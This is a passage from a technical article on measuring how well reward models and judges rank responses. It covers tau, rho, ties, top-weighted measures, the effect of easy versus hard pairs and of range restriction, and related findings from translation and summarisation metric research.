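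For rho, tied responses usually get the average of the places they occupy. The four explanations share places 1 to 4, so each gets rank 2.5. The evaluator then has to compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks, because the shortcut formula with $\sum d_i^2$ is valid only without ties. In this example the shortcut gives 0.75 instead of 0.71. For a scorer that gives every response the same score, it gives exactly 0.5, although those scores contain no information about order.

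### Correct and incorrect answers

When a program or an answer key supplies the gold labels, each response is either correct or incorrect. If a prompt has $m$ correct and $k$ incorrect responses, only the $m\times k$ pairs with one of each have a right order. Accuracy on those pairs, with score ties counted as half right, equals the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC). The curve plots the share of correct responses that score above a cut-off against the share of incorrect ones that do, as the cut-off is lowered. Peng and colleagues used ROC-AUC to test their reward model.

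Tau-b and rho are poor choices here. A reward model that gives every response a different score cannot match the ties in the gold labels, so even a perfect one falls short of 1. The highest tau-b it can reach is $\sqrt{mk/P}$. With two correct responses out of four, this ceiling is 0.82. With one correct response out of 32, it is 0.25, and the ceiling for rho is 0.30. An average of tau-b over many prompts therefore depends on how many responses were correct. The area under the curve can reach 1 for any prompt with both correct and incorrect responses. A prompt whose responses are all correct or all incorrect contains no ordered pair, so the evaluator has to leave it out.

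### What translation researchers changed

Machine translation gives the clearest evidence of how much the treatment of ties matters. Human raters often give two translations the same score, partly because many translations now have no errors. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) reports that between 15% and 53% of pairs had tied human scores in the test sets it examined.

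If a metric also gives those two translations equal scores, the pair drops out of tau-b. The metric avoids a penalty but gets no credit for being right. *Ties Matter* proposed to count such pairs as correct, and every one-sided tie as an error:

$$\text{acc}_{eq}=\frac{C+T_{sg}}{P}$$

Most metrics output long decimals and almost never produce a tie, so the paper added tie calibration. For each metric, this procedure treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, and it picks the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. The new measure changed the ranking of the metrics in the paper. The WMT contest adopted the measure in 2023 in place of Kendall's tau for judging scores on individual translations, and still used it in 2025.

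Perrella and colleagues found that the calibration favours metrics with continuous scores, because a threshold can adjust their number of ties almost freely, which it cannot do for a metric that outputs only a few whole-number scores. They took GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4-based metric of the second kind, and added random noise that broke ties but was too small to change the order of any two different scores. On Chinese-to-English data with all human ties removed, the noisy copy would have ranked second among the metrics they compared, and the original second to last.

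Where the human scores differ, the noisy copy gains half a point on average for each tie it breaks, because $\text{acc}_{eq}$ gives a tie no credit and a random guess is right half the time. Choosing the threshold on separate data did not solve the problem, because the ranking then depended on whether that data had a similar share of human ties.

A further objection is that both tau and $\text{acc}_{eq}$ ignore the size of differences, so a trivial difference between two human scores counts as much as a serious one. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes a measure that keeps the sizes, called Pairwise Difference Pearson. For every pair of translations of the same text, it takes the difference between their metric scores, $\Delta s$, and between their human scores, $\Delta g$. It then correlates the two over all texts at once. Each pair enters in both directions, so the averages are zero and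 the formula reduces to:

$$\text{PDP}=\frac{\sum\Delta s\,\Delta g}{\sqrt{\sum\Delta s^2\,\sum\Delta g^2}}$$

A prompt offset does not affect the result.

The paper's best evidence for the new measure comes from repeat human ratings, which should rank above automatic metrics. On English-to-German data from 2023, two further rounds of human ratings came first and second under PDP, but fifth and eighth under $\text{acc}_{eq}$. On data from 2024, a control metric that is given only the translation, and so can't check it against the source, ranked 16th of 26 under PDP and sixth under $\text{acc}_{eq}$. However, a single extreme score can distort PDP, as it can any Pearson correlation. PDP also assumes that a two-point gap means the same on every prompt. Bradley–Terry training gives some support for this assumption, but few evaluators check it.

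Not much of the translation debate carries over to best-of-n selection, where the choice between two equally good responses makes no difference. The simplest rule for best-of-n is to leave out pairs with equal gold labels and give half credit when the reward model's scores are tied. Rewarding correctly predicted ties makes more sense if the user needs to know when two responses are equally good and the gold labels are fine enough to show it. Two responses rated 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can still differ in quality, and Gao, Hu and colleagues caution that ties on such a coarse scale may not be reliable.

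### Averaging over prompts

With four responses there are only six pairs, so without ties tau can take only seven values. The four responses can be in 24 orders:

| Wrong pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Number of orders | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A scorer that guesses gets a tau of 0.67 or more on one prompt in six. Its tau has a standard deviation of 0.49, so the result for a single prompt is almost meaningless, but the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of only about 0.016. Evaluators therefore compute the coefficient for each prompt and then average. Ranking all the responses together would also remove the coarseness, but the resulting pooled correlation measures something different.

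An evaluator can also count the correct same-prompt pairs across the whole pool and divide once. The two methods agree if every prompt has the same number of responses and there are no ties. Otherwise, the single division gives more weight to prompts with many responses. A prompt with nine responses has 36 pairs, so it counts six times as much as a prompt with four responses, which has 6 pairs.

If a judge gives every response to a prompt the same score, the formulas for tau-b and rho both divide zero by zero. Translation researchers call this the NaN problem, after the "not a number" value that software returns. Many programs silently skip such prompts when they average the coefficients. Judges are then tested on different prompts, and a judge is not penalised for giving all responses the same score on the hardest ones. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* sets its own measure to 0 when all the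 predicted differences are the same, and the same rule works for single prompts. Half credit for ties needs no special rule, since a prompt with all scores tied gets an accuracy of 50%.

### When only the best response matters

Best-of-n selection uses only the top of the ranking, but neither tau nor rho gives the top extra weight. A third scorer, Z, ranks the six responses 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 3. It puts the worst response third, which is the mirror image of Y's mistake. Y and Z have the same tau and the same rho, but only Z picks the best response.

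Wen and colleagues test three measures that put more weight on the top of the ranking. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the gold rank of the response the reward model scores highest, so picking the second-best response gives 0.5. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over prompts.

Their best-of-five measure is the recovery that Landesberg used, computed for each prompt. It requires gold scores, while the other two measures require only a gold order.

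Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, comes from search engine evaluation and takes the whole ranking into account. Here, each response's gain is the number of responses that the gold labels place below it. The usual version divides each gain by $\log_2(p+1)$, where $p$ is the response's position in the scorer's ranking, so lower positions count for less. It then adds up the results and divides by the total for a perfect ranking.

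For the three scorers, with gold quality falling by one point from each response to the next:

| Scorer | Tau | Rho | Reciprocal rank | Recovery | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

X and Y both choose the second-best response, so the large difference in their rhos has no effect on best-of-six selection. NDCG puts the scorers in a sensible order, but its values are high even for poor rankings. A random ranking of these six responses averages 0.80, and a completely reversed one gets 0.61. A published NDCG of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the value for random ranking.

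Top-weighted measures such as reciprocal rank and recovery use only one choice per prompt and ignore the order of the rest, so they usually need more prompts to separate two similar reward models. They also depend on the number of candidates. If a developer removes the best response and samples again, the order of the lower-ranked responses starts to matter, and tau contains information about that order that reciprocal rank lacks.

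## Working out what the mix of easy and hard pairs does to the score

Suppose a hypothetical reward model orders 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard pairs correctly. With no change to the model, its overall accuracy is 66% if 20% of the pairs in the pool are easy and 84% if 80% are easy.

### Averaging over strata

To calculate this effect in general, divide the pairs into strata, each containing comparisons of similar difficulty. Let $w_k$ be stratum $k$'s share of all pairs and $A_k$ the accuracy within it. Correct pairs simply add up across strata, so overall accuracy is a weighted average, and without ties the same is true of tau:

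$$A=\sum_k w_kA_k,\qquad \tau=\sum_k w_k\tau_k,\qquad \tau_k=2A_k-1$$

The reward model in the example has a tau of 0.80 on easy pairs and 0.20 on hard ones. Its overall tau is 0.32 in the first pool and 0.68 in the second.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the weights matter. It pairs a correct response with one that contains a subtle error. Each response comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which gives nine combinations. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three of them, which Liu and colleagues call easy. The styles match in another three, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones.

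One of the best reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the hard combinations, which is worse than guessing. Each of the three kinds of combination makes up a third of the comparisons, so the model's accuracy on the other two must average about 82%. The same model would have scored 64% if half the comparisons had been hard, and 78% if a tenth had been.

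Spearman's rho needs different weights, because wrong pairs count in proportion to their distance in the gold order. For $n$ responses, the distances of all pairs add up to $n(n^2-1)/6$, and putting this into the textbook formula gives

$$\rho=1-2\,\frac{\sum_{\text{wrong pairs}}(j-i)}{\sum_{\text{all pairs}}(j-i)}$$

where $i<j$ are the gold ranks of the two responses. Replacing every distance with 1 turns this into the formula for tau. Rho is therefore also an average over strata, but a stratum's weight is its share of the total distance. Easy pairs tend to be far apart in the gold order, so they usually have more weight in rho than in tau.

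### A group of bad responses

Suppose that a share $p$ of the responses in a large pool are bad, and that both the gold labels and the scorer rank every bad response below every good one. If we draw two responses at random, both are bad with probability $p^2$, both are good with probability $(1-p)^2$, and one is bad and the other good with probability $2p(1-p)$. The scorer gets all of these mixed pairs right, so their tau is 1. The weighted average is

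$$\tau=2p(1-p)+p^2\tau_1+(1-p)^2\tau_2$$

where $\tau_1$ measures agreement within the bad group and $\tau_2$ within the good group.

For rho, the weights come from distances. The total distance in a group grows with the cube of its size, so pairs within the bad group hold $p^3$ of the pool's total and pairs within the good group hold $(1-p)^3$. The mixed pairs hold the rest, which is $3p(1-p)$:

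$$\rho=3p(1-p)+p^3\rho_1+(1-p)^3\rho_2$$

Kokol Bukovšek, Lazić and colleagues (2026), in *The exact region determined by Spearman's footrule, Gini's gamma and Kendall's tau*, prove a version for any number of groups. If group $k$ contains a share $s_k$ of the responses, then

$$\tau=1-\sum_k s_k^2(1-\tau_k),\qquad \rho=1-\sum_k s_k^3(1-\rho_k)$$

The first terms of the two-group formulas show what a scorer gets for separating bad responses from good ones and guessing within each group:

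| Share of bad responses | Accuracy | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With equal groups, the mixed pairs make up half of all pairs but account for three quarters of the total distance, so this mix raises rho more than tau. An evaluator who saw a rho of 0.75 might conclude that the scorer ranks responses well, when it can only separate the two groups.

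If the scorer did worse than guessing by exactly reversing the order within each of the two equal groups, tau would fall to 0 but rho would still be 0.50. Statisticians call this conflict between the whole and its parts Simpson's paradox. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes a dataset built to show it, in which hours of study correlate with grades at 0.63 overall but about −0.96 within each group of students.

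The same weights make real improvements look small. When the two groups are the same size, agreement within them gets only a quarter of the weight in rho. Raising rho within both groups from 0 to 0.40 would be a large gain for anyone choosing among good responses, but it raises the overall rho only from 0.75 to 0.85.

Kokol Bukovšek and colleagues note that only a group's size matters in these formulas, not its position in the ranking. A group of outstanding responses at the top therefore has the same effect as an equally large group of bad ones at the bottom. Suppose a scorer ranks a pool perfectly except that it orders the best 20% of responses randomly among themselves. The general formula gives it a tau of 0.96 and a rho of 0.99. Given many candidates, best-of-n selection with this scorer would nearly always pick a response from the top 20%, but its choice within that group would be random.

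Pools with responses from several language models of very different strength can have more than two groups. If a pool has five groups of equal size and a scorer puts the groups in the right order but guesses within them, tau is 0.80 and rho is 0.96. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for often taking the better response from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model. A scorer could do well on such a pool by recognising which model wrote each response.

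Scorers rarely separate the two groups perfectly. If the scorer orders only a share $a$ of the mixed pairs correctly, the first term of the tau formula becomes $2p(1-p)(2a-1)$. With equal groups and 90% of mixed pairs correct, a scorer that guesses within the groups gets a tau of 0.40, compared with 0.50 under perfect separation.

The formulas also need a correction when each prompt has only a few responses. With $b$ bad and $g$ good responses to a prompt, and $n=b+g$, the exact weight of the mixed pairs is

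$$\frac{2bg}{n(n-1)}\ \text{for tau},\qquad \frac{3bg}{n^2-1}\ \text{for rho}$$

The blue-sky prompt has four sound explanations and one copied question, so these weights are 0.40 and 0.50. The large-pool formulas would give 0.32 and 0.48.

This affects how a developer should add bad responses to a pool. Suppose every prompt has four responses and a quarter of all responses are bad. If each response is bad independently of the others, 37.5% of the same-prompt pairs are mixed on average. If the developer puts exactly one bad response in every set of four, half of the pairs are mixed. A scorer that can only tell bad responses from the rest averages 69% accuracy in the first case and 75% in the second.

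### The spread of quality

Many pools have no clear divide between good and bad responses. For these pools, take the simple case in which the score is quality plus independent noise and both follow bell curves, but let the two widths differ. Wen and colleagues use this model to relate accuracy to overoptimisation. If quality has standard deviation $\sigma_q$ and the noise $\sigma_n$, the Pearson correlation between score and quality is

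$$r=\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_n^2}}$$

For a random pair of responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation $r$. The scorer orders the pair correctly if both differences have the same sign. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the probability that both are positive, a result known as Sheppard's theorem. It is $\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin r$. By symmetry, the probability that both are negative is the same, so

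$$A=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Tau is then $2A-1=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, the formula used for the earlier conversion table, and rho in a large pool is again $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac r2$. Wen and colleagues wrote accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but Sheppard's theorem gives the exact value, which can also be written as $\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan(\sigma_q/\sigma_n)$. Accuracy therefore depends only on the ratio of the spread of quality to the spread of the noise.

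The table applies these formulas to a constructed scorer. The scorer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every row, and only the pool changes.

| Spread of quality | Pairs with a gap under 0.5 | Pairs with a gap over 2 | Accuracy | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 28% | 16% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 14% | 48% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.89 |

At any quality gap, the scorer is equally accurate in all three pools. It orders 64% of pairs correctly at a gap of 0.5, 76% at 1, and 92% at 2. The wider pools contain more pairs with large gaps.

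The fall in correlation when a sample covers a narrower range is called range restriction, and medical statisticians have warned about it for decades. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two instruments that measure how fast people can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94 over all 17 people, but 0.88 among those with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. They point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the instruments agree worse in both halves than overall.

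Their later note, *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011), discusses a study of waist size and body mass index that made a similar mistake. The researchers took the weaker correlations within some weight categories as a medical finding. Bland and Altman see no point in looking within categories when the whole group shows a clear relation. That advice suits someone who will use the measurement on the whole group, but best-of-n candidates from one policy may differ little in quality, so the developer needs to know the agreement within a narrow range.

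Evaluators can also be too quick to blame range restriction for a low correlation. *Periodicity-Driven Adaptive Localization of Respiratory Regions for Non-Contact Respiration Monitoring* tests a method for measuring the breathing rate of sleeping infants without touching them. The correlation with the true rate was 0.96 in one part of the data, where the true rates had a standard deviation of 8.0 breaths per minute, and 0.13 in another, where the standard deviation was 2.4. The paper attributes this partly to range restriction. As a rough check, the formula for $r$ implies noise of about 2.3 breaths per minute at the wider spread, and the same noise at the narrower spread would give a correlation of about 0.73. Most of the drop to 0.13 must therefore have another cause. An evaluator whose reward model has a low correlation on a narrow pool can make the same calculation before attributing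 the result to range restriction.

The model assumes that scorers of generated content become more accurate as the quality gap widens. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern in reward models for speech quality, which it tested on pairs sorted by the difference in their average human ratings. Even the best model had error rates of 40% or more on the pairs with the smallest differences, and the error rates of all the models fell markedly as the difference grew.

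Accuracy does not always rise steadily as the gap widens. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), pairwise comparisons by a language model were 55.1% accurate at a gap of one rating point, 63.5% at two and 64.4% at three, but only 56.2% at four. The last figure comes from 53 pairs, so its standard error is about seven percentage points, and the drop may be due to chance.

Each of the three accuracies in the table is correct for a policy whose responses vary as much as those in the corresponding pool. Under these assumptions, the scorer is more useful when the responses vary more. Recovery in best-of-n selection, which equals $r$ here, is 45%, 71% and 89% in the three pools. Accuracy measured on a wide pool therefore overstates how well the scorer will perform on a policy whose responses vary less.

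The arctangent formula shows roughly how large that mistake can be. If the spread of quality halves and the noise stays the same, an accuracy of 90% falls to 82%, 80% falls to 69%, and 70% falls to 61%. These figures are rough because real reward models don't always fit the formula's assumptions. For example, Wen and colleagues found outliers from the relationship between accuracy and overoptimisation that these assumptions imply.

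Rho has a further complication, because its expected value depends on the number of responses. Xu and colleagues give the exact formula for $n$ responses:

$$E(\rho)=\frac{6}{\pi(n+1)}\left[\arcsin r+(n-2)\arcsin\frac r2\right]$$

For the scorer in the middle row of the table, this gives an expected rho of 0.58 with four responses per prompt, compared with 0.69 in a large pool. Two studies that average rho over prompts are therefore hard to compare if one uses four responses per prompt and the other uses sixteen. The expected tau is 0.50 for any number of responses.

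Range restriction also affects rankings of whole systems. ROUGE is a metric that scores summaries by their overlap with reference texts. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) estimate that its correlation with human judgments is near 0 when they compare only systems with small differences in score.

A leaderboard can also look stable just because its entries are far apart. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared rankings of six language models by different pools of human annotators and found no change in the order. But the ranking contained one large gap, and when the researchers resampled the test items, at least one model changed place 28% of the time. They estimate that two models less than about 4.3 percentage points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the annotators change. A longer leaderboard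 has more pairs of models this close together, so the same disagreement between annotators would change its order more.

### When the mix decides which reward model wins

So far the mix has changed the score of a single reward model. It can also change which of two reward models comes first. In a constructed example, model A orders 98% of easy pairs and 62% of hard pairs correctly, and model B orders 92% and 70%. Their overall accuracies depend on the share of easy pairs:

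| Share of easy pairs | Model A | Model B | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.2% | 74.4% | B |
| 50% | 80.0% | 81.0% | B |
| 57% | 82.6% | 82.6% | Equal |
| 80% | 90.8% | 87.6% | A |

Model A leads by 6 points on easy pairs, and model B leads by 8 points on hard ones. Their overall scores are equal when the share of easy pairs is $8/(8+6)$, or about 57%. A scores higher overall only when the share is above that.

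A statistical test on a larger sample from the same pool cannot settle whether A or B is better, because their order depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. A developer whose policy often produces broken responses may have good reason to prefer A, while B is probably the better choice for one whose policy produces mostly sound responses.

When there are no ties, tau always gives the same winner as accuracy, but rho may not. Suppose half the responses in a large pool are bad, and the easy pairs are those with one bad response and one that isn't. Suppose also that within the easy pairs and within the hard pairs, each model's errors are unrelated to the distance between the two responses. Half of the pairs are then easy, so tau is 0.60 for A and 0.62 for B. In rho, the easy pairs have three quarters of the weight, so rho is 0.78 for A and 0.73 for B. An evaluator could therefore make either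 model the winner on the same pool by choosing the coefficient.

Changing the sizes of the strata can't reverse the ranking of two models by accuracy if one is more accurate in every stratum and both are scored on the same pool. The difference between their overall accuracies is then a weighted average of positive numbers, so it is always positive. The ranking could still reverse if the pairs inside a stratum change, for example if hard pairs about code replace hard pairs about history. The result also may not hold for rho, which gives pairs within a stratum unequal weights.

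The guarantee also fails when the models are tested on different pools. Suppose model C orders 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard pairs correctly, while model D orders 93% and 60% correctly. If C's developers use a pool with 20% easy pairs, they will report 71%. If D's developers use a pool with 80% easy pairs, they will report 86%, even though D is worse on both kinds. A fair comparison would require reweighting both results to the same mix, which is possible only if both developers publish their accuracy on easy and hard pairs separately.

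### How easy pairs hide differences

Easy pairs can make reward models hard to tell apart even when they don't change their ranking. When two models are equally accurate on easy pairs, the difference between their overall accuracies is the difference on hard pairs times the share of hard pairs. In a pool with 80% easy pairs, a ten-point lead on hard pairs becomes a two-point lead overall.

Adding easy pairs doesn't help to detect that lead. Suppose two models each order 98% of easy pairs correctly, but one orders 70% of hard pairs correctly and the other 60%. If the models make their errors independently, 200 hard pairs give an expected lead of ten percentage points, about 2.1 times its standard error. Adding 800 easy pairs cuts the expected lead to two points, about 1.8 times its standard error, so the evaluator has slightly weaker evidence after labelling five times as many pairs. With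 1,000 hard pairs instead, the expected lead would be about 4.7 times its standard error.

*Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that supervise AI agents, gives this as a reason to avoid pairs that are too easy. In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which tests whether reward models can recognise qualities such as harmlessness and coherence, one model scored 79.6% on the easy version and 64.5% on the hard one. The paper notes that differences can show up on the hard version that may not be visible on the easy one.

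The same thing happens on leaderboards for language models. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) studied multiple-choice tests, where changes such as reordering the options can alter a model's answer. Models next to each other on the leaderboard tied on every question that both answered stably. The questions they were least sure about accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbours.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues against evaluating judges on a pool of only the hardest pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels for close pairs are very noisy, so a judge's disagreement with them is weak evidence against the judge, much weaker than a disagreement about two responses of very different quality.

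Errors in the gold labels shrink the measured difference between two models most on close pairs. If a label is correct with probability $q$, and its errors are unrelated to those of the models, the measured difference is the true difference times $2q-1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is correct about 55% of the time when the quality gap is 0.2, so a true lead of ten points is measured as about one point. At a gap of 3, the label is correct about 95% of the time and the same lead would be measured as about nine points, but competent models seldom differ that much on such easy pairs.

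The most informative pairs are therefore those that reward models often get wrong even though the gold label is reliable. *RM-Bench* includes two one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ only in whether the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, which is correct, or entanglement. A person who knows the physics can label this pair with confidence, but one reward model gave the two responses almost the same score, 4.48 and 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong one a higher score, 4.66.

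## Measuring how far easy comparisons raise a score

Calculating the effect of the mix requires the accuracy in each stratum, but many published pools do not label their pairs as easy or hard. An evaluator can still measure how much easy comparisons raise a score by changing the pool and computing the score again. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers who study metrics for translation, summarisation and grammar correction developed three ways to do this: removing outliers, comparing only neighbours in the ranking, and keeping only close pairs. Their studies mostly rank whole systems, each with an average score. A test from 2026 instead adds an easy response to every prompt.

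### Removing outliers

At the 2019 WMT contest, several metrics correlated strongly with human ratings across all the translation systems but weakly or negatively across the best four. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined how the other systems affected these correlations. The English-to-German contest had 22 systems, two much worse than the rest. The researchers repeatedly drew ten systems at random and computed Pearson's r between metric scores and human ratings. Whenever the sample included the worst system, every metric's correlation was above 0.97.

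They then removed both poor systems from the full set:

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation only with its source text, did not correlate with human ratings among the other 20 systems. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, correlated almost as well as ESIM until the outliers were removed.

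To decide which systems are outliers, Mathur and colleagues use only the human ratings. A system that people rate as ordinary but a metric scores very badly is evidence about the metric, so it has to stay. For gold ratings $g_i$, the rule is:

$$\text{MAD}=1.483\times\text{median}\,|g_i-\text{median}(g)|,\qquad z_i=\frac{g_i-\text{median}(g)}{\text{MAD}}$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, and the rule removes any item whose $z_i$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose five responses have gold ratings of 82, 80, 78, 75 and 10. The median is 78, the median distance from it is 3, and the MAD is about 4.4. The last response has a $z$ of about −15, so the rule removes it. The usual method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would have kept it, because the bad response lowers the mean to 65 and raises the standard deviation to 31, which leaves it only 1.8 standard deviations below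 the mean.

The rule fails on coarse gold scales. If three of five responses are rated 4, the MAD is zero, and the formula divides by zero. An evaluator with such labels needs a fixed cut-off, chosen before looking at the reward model's scores.

Rank correlations are less sensitive to outliers than Pearson's r. A metric that ranked the two poor systems last and ordered the other 20 at random would have an expected tau of 0.17 and rho of 0.25, by the formulas for a group of bad responses. Outliers raise rank correlations much more in small sets such as the blue-sky example, where the same kind of scorer has a tau of 0.40 and a rho of 0.50.

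Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. On Gujarati-to-English, removing them raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had scored a very poor system too highly. If a reward model scores gibberish highly, removing the gibberish would likewise raise its correlation, but it would also remove the model's worst failure from the evaluation. The correlations with and without outliers therefore both belong in the results.

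### Comparing neighbours in the ranking

Even without outliers, a set of systems can cover a wide range of quality. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, narrowed the range with a sliding window. They sorted 12 grammar-correction systems by human ranking and computed each metric's correlation over the top four systems, then over the second to fifth, and so on. They repeated this with windows of eight systems.

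In windows of four systems, Pearson's r varied between positive and negative for most metrics. Three commonly used metrics, M², ERRANT and GLEU, often had no correlation or a negative one. Results were steadier in windows of eight. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that most metrics are not precise enough to distinguish strong systems of similar quality.

Chance could produce much of the same pattern. Mathur and colleagues had tried windows on German-to-English translation, where BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on the top four, even though the two windows share three systems. YiSi-2 also reached a perfect correlation in some English-to-German windows, although it had none overall without the outliers. For a metric that scores at random, Spearman's rho has a standard deviation of 0.58 over four items and 0.38 over eight, so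 a single window of four is very weak evidence. In the grammar study, two metrics built on the language model BERT, SOME and IMPARA, kept fairly high correlations as the window moved. This is the better evidence in that study because luck is less likely to explain it.

The method works better for reward models than for systems, because a contest has only one ranking of perhaps a dozen systems, while an evaluation pool can have a thousand prompts with a dozen responses each. The evaluator can sort each prompt's responses by gold label, compute tau or rho in every window, and average each window over the prompts. For a scorer that guesses at random, averaging over a thousand prompts reduces the standard error of rho in a window of four to about 0.02. The averages show whether a reward model's mistakes are concentrated among good responses or bad ones, and the top window matters most for best-of-n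 selection with many candidates.

### Keeping only close pairs

Deutsch and colleagues applied the idea to pairs by computing Kendall's tau only on pairs of systems whose metric scores differed by less than a chosen margin. They did this because the systems in the usual tests of ROUGE often differ by five points or more, while new systems usually improve on earlier ones by much less. In the recent summarisation papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement on a standard news dataset was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, a version of ROUGE based on single words.

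On the SummEval dataset, BERTScore, a metric that uses BERT to compare a summary with a reference, had a tau of 0.77 over all pairs of systems and 0.42 over the closest 20%. ROUGE's tau fell from 0.45 over all pairs to 0.08 over pairs less than 0.5 points apart, and on a second dataset, REALSumm, it fell from 0.73 to 0.0.

These figures come from few pairs. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and a fifth of them is 24. With 24 pairs and no ties, a tau of 0.42 means 17 right and 7 wrong, and 0.08 means 13 right and 11 wrong. Deutsch and colleagues call the results their best estimates and say that so few pairs may not allow definite conclusions.

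Some fall is also unavoidable for any scorer. If scores and gold labels follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$, the probability that the scorer has a pair in the right order is

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,z}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two scores, in standard deviations of such differences, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. As $z$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 50%, however good the scorer is. In the closest fifth of pairs, $z$ is below about 0.25. Converting each overall tau to $r$ and averaging the formula over this range gives a rough prediction:

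| Metric on SummEval | Tau, all pairs | Tau, closest 20% | Predicted tau, closest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

ROUGE did about as well as the formula predicts and BERTScore somewhat better, though 24 pairs are too few to establish the difference. So neither metric is unusually bad at close comparisons, given its overall tau. But published improvements are usually this small, and readers who judge them by an overall tau of 0.45 or 0.77 will trust them too much.

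Deutsch and colleagues choose pairs by the metric's own margin. This suits someone who sees a lead of 0.5 points and wants to know how far to trust it. It works poorly for comparing scorers, because each scorer then has a different set of pairs, and it leaves out confident mistakes, in which the worse item has a large lead. Choosing pairs by the quality gap in the gold labels avoids both problems. Under the bell-curve assumption, the formula also holds with the quality gap in place of the score difference, so the expected fall is the same.

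A scorer's margin can also be a weak guide to difficulty. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5 as a judge, the difference between the judge's top two scores correlated only 0.16 with the spread of the gold labels. Some large margins came from prompts where every response was mediocre and the judge scored one higher, apparently for a superficial reason. On 99% of prompts, the top score was tied, so there was no margin.

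### Adding an easy response

An evaluator can also add easy comparisons, instead of removing them, and see how far the score rises. Kobayashi and colleagues did this by adding the uncorrected text to their 12 systems, as if it were the output of a thirteenth. People ranked it last. Metrics that score individual edits mostly give unedited text the lowest possible score, so they ranked it last too. The addition raised the range of the 11 metrics' Pearson correlations from 0.63–0.91 to 0.90–0.98, which made the metrics hard to tell apart.

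Adding excellent output instead, in the form of fluent rewrites by people and GPT-3.5, lowered the correlation for many scorers. ERRANT's correlation fell from 0.70 to −0.50 because it compares edits with those in a reference, and fluent rewrites make many edits that the reference lacks. SOME's correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93. A large quality gap therefore makes a comparison easy only for scorers that can measure that kind of quality.

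Landesberg ran the test on a judge. Each prompt in the dataset has a fifth response, written by a Llama model with instructions to be unhelpful, which the main analysis leaves out. Including it changed the results as follows:

| Responses per prompt | Pooled correlation | Sign agreement | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar ones | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| The same four plus the bad one | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

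Sign agreement is pairwise accuracy with ties dropped. The judge's scores for the original four responses are the same in both rows. As Landesberg added more easy pairs, the pooled correlation reached 0.89.

The 88.2% can be reconstructed from other figures in the paper. Four similar responses form six pairs, and pairing the bad response with each similar response adds four easy pairs, so 40% of all pairs are easy. The judge orders 98.2% of the easy pairs correctly. If dropping ties left the mix unchanged, sign agreement would be $0.6\times67.6\%+0.4\times98.2\%=79.8\%$, well below the published 88.2%.

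The rest of the rise comes from ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the similar pairs. Dropping those ties leaves about two of the six hard pairs per prompt. If the judge ties none of the easy pairs, all four remain:

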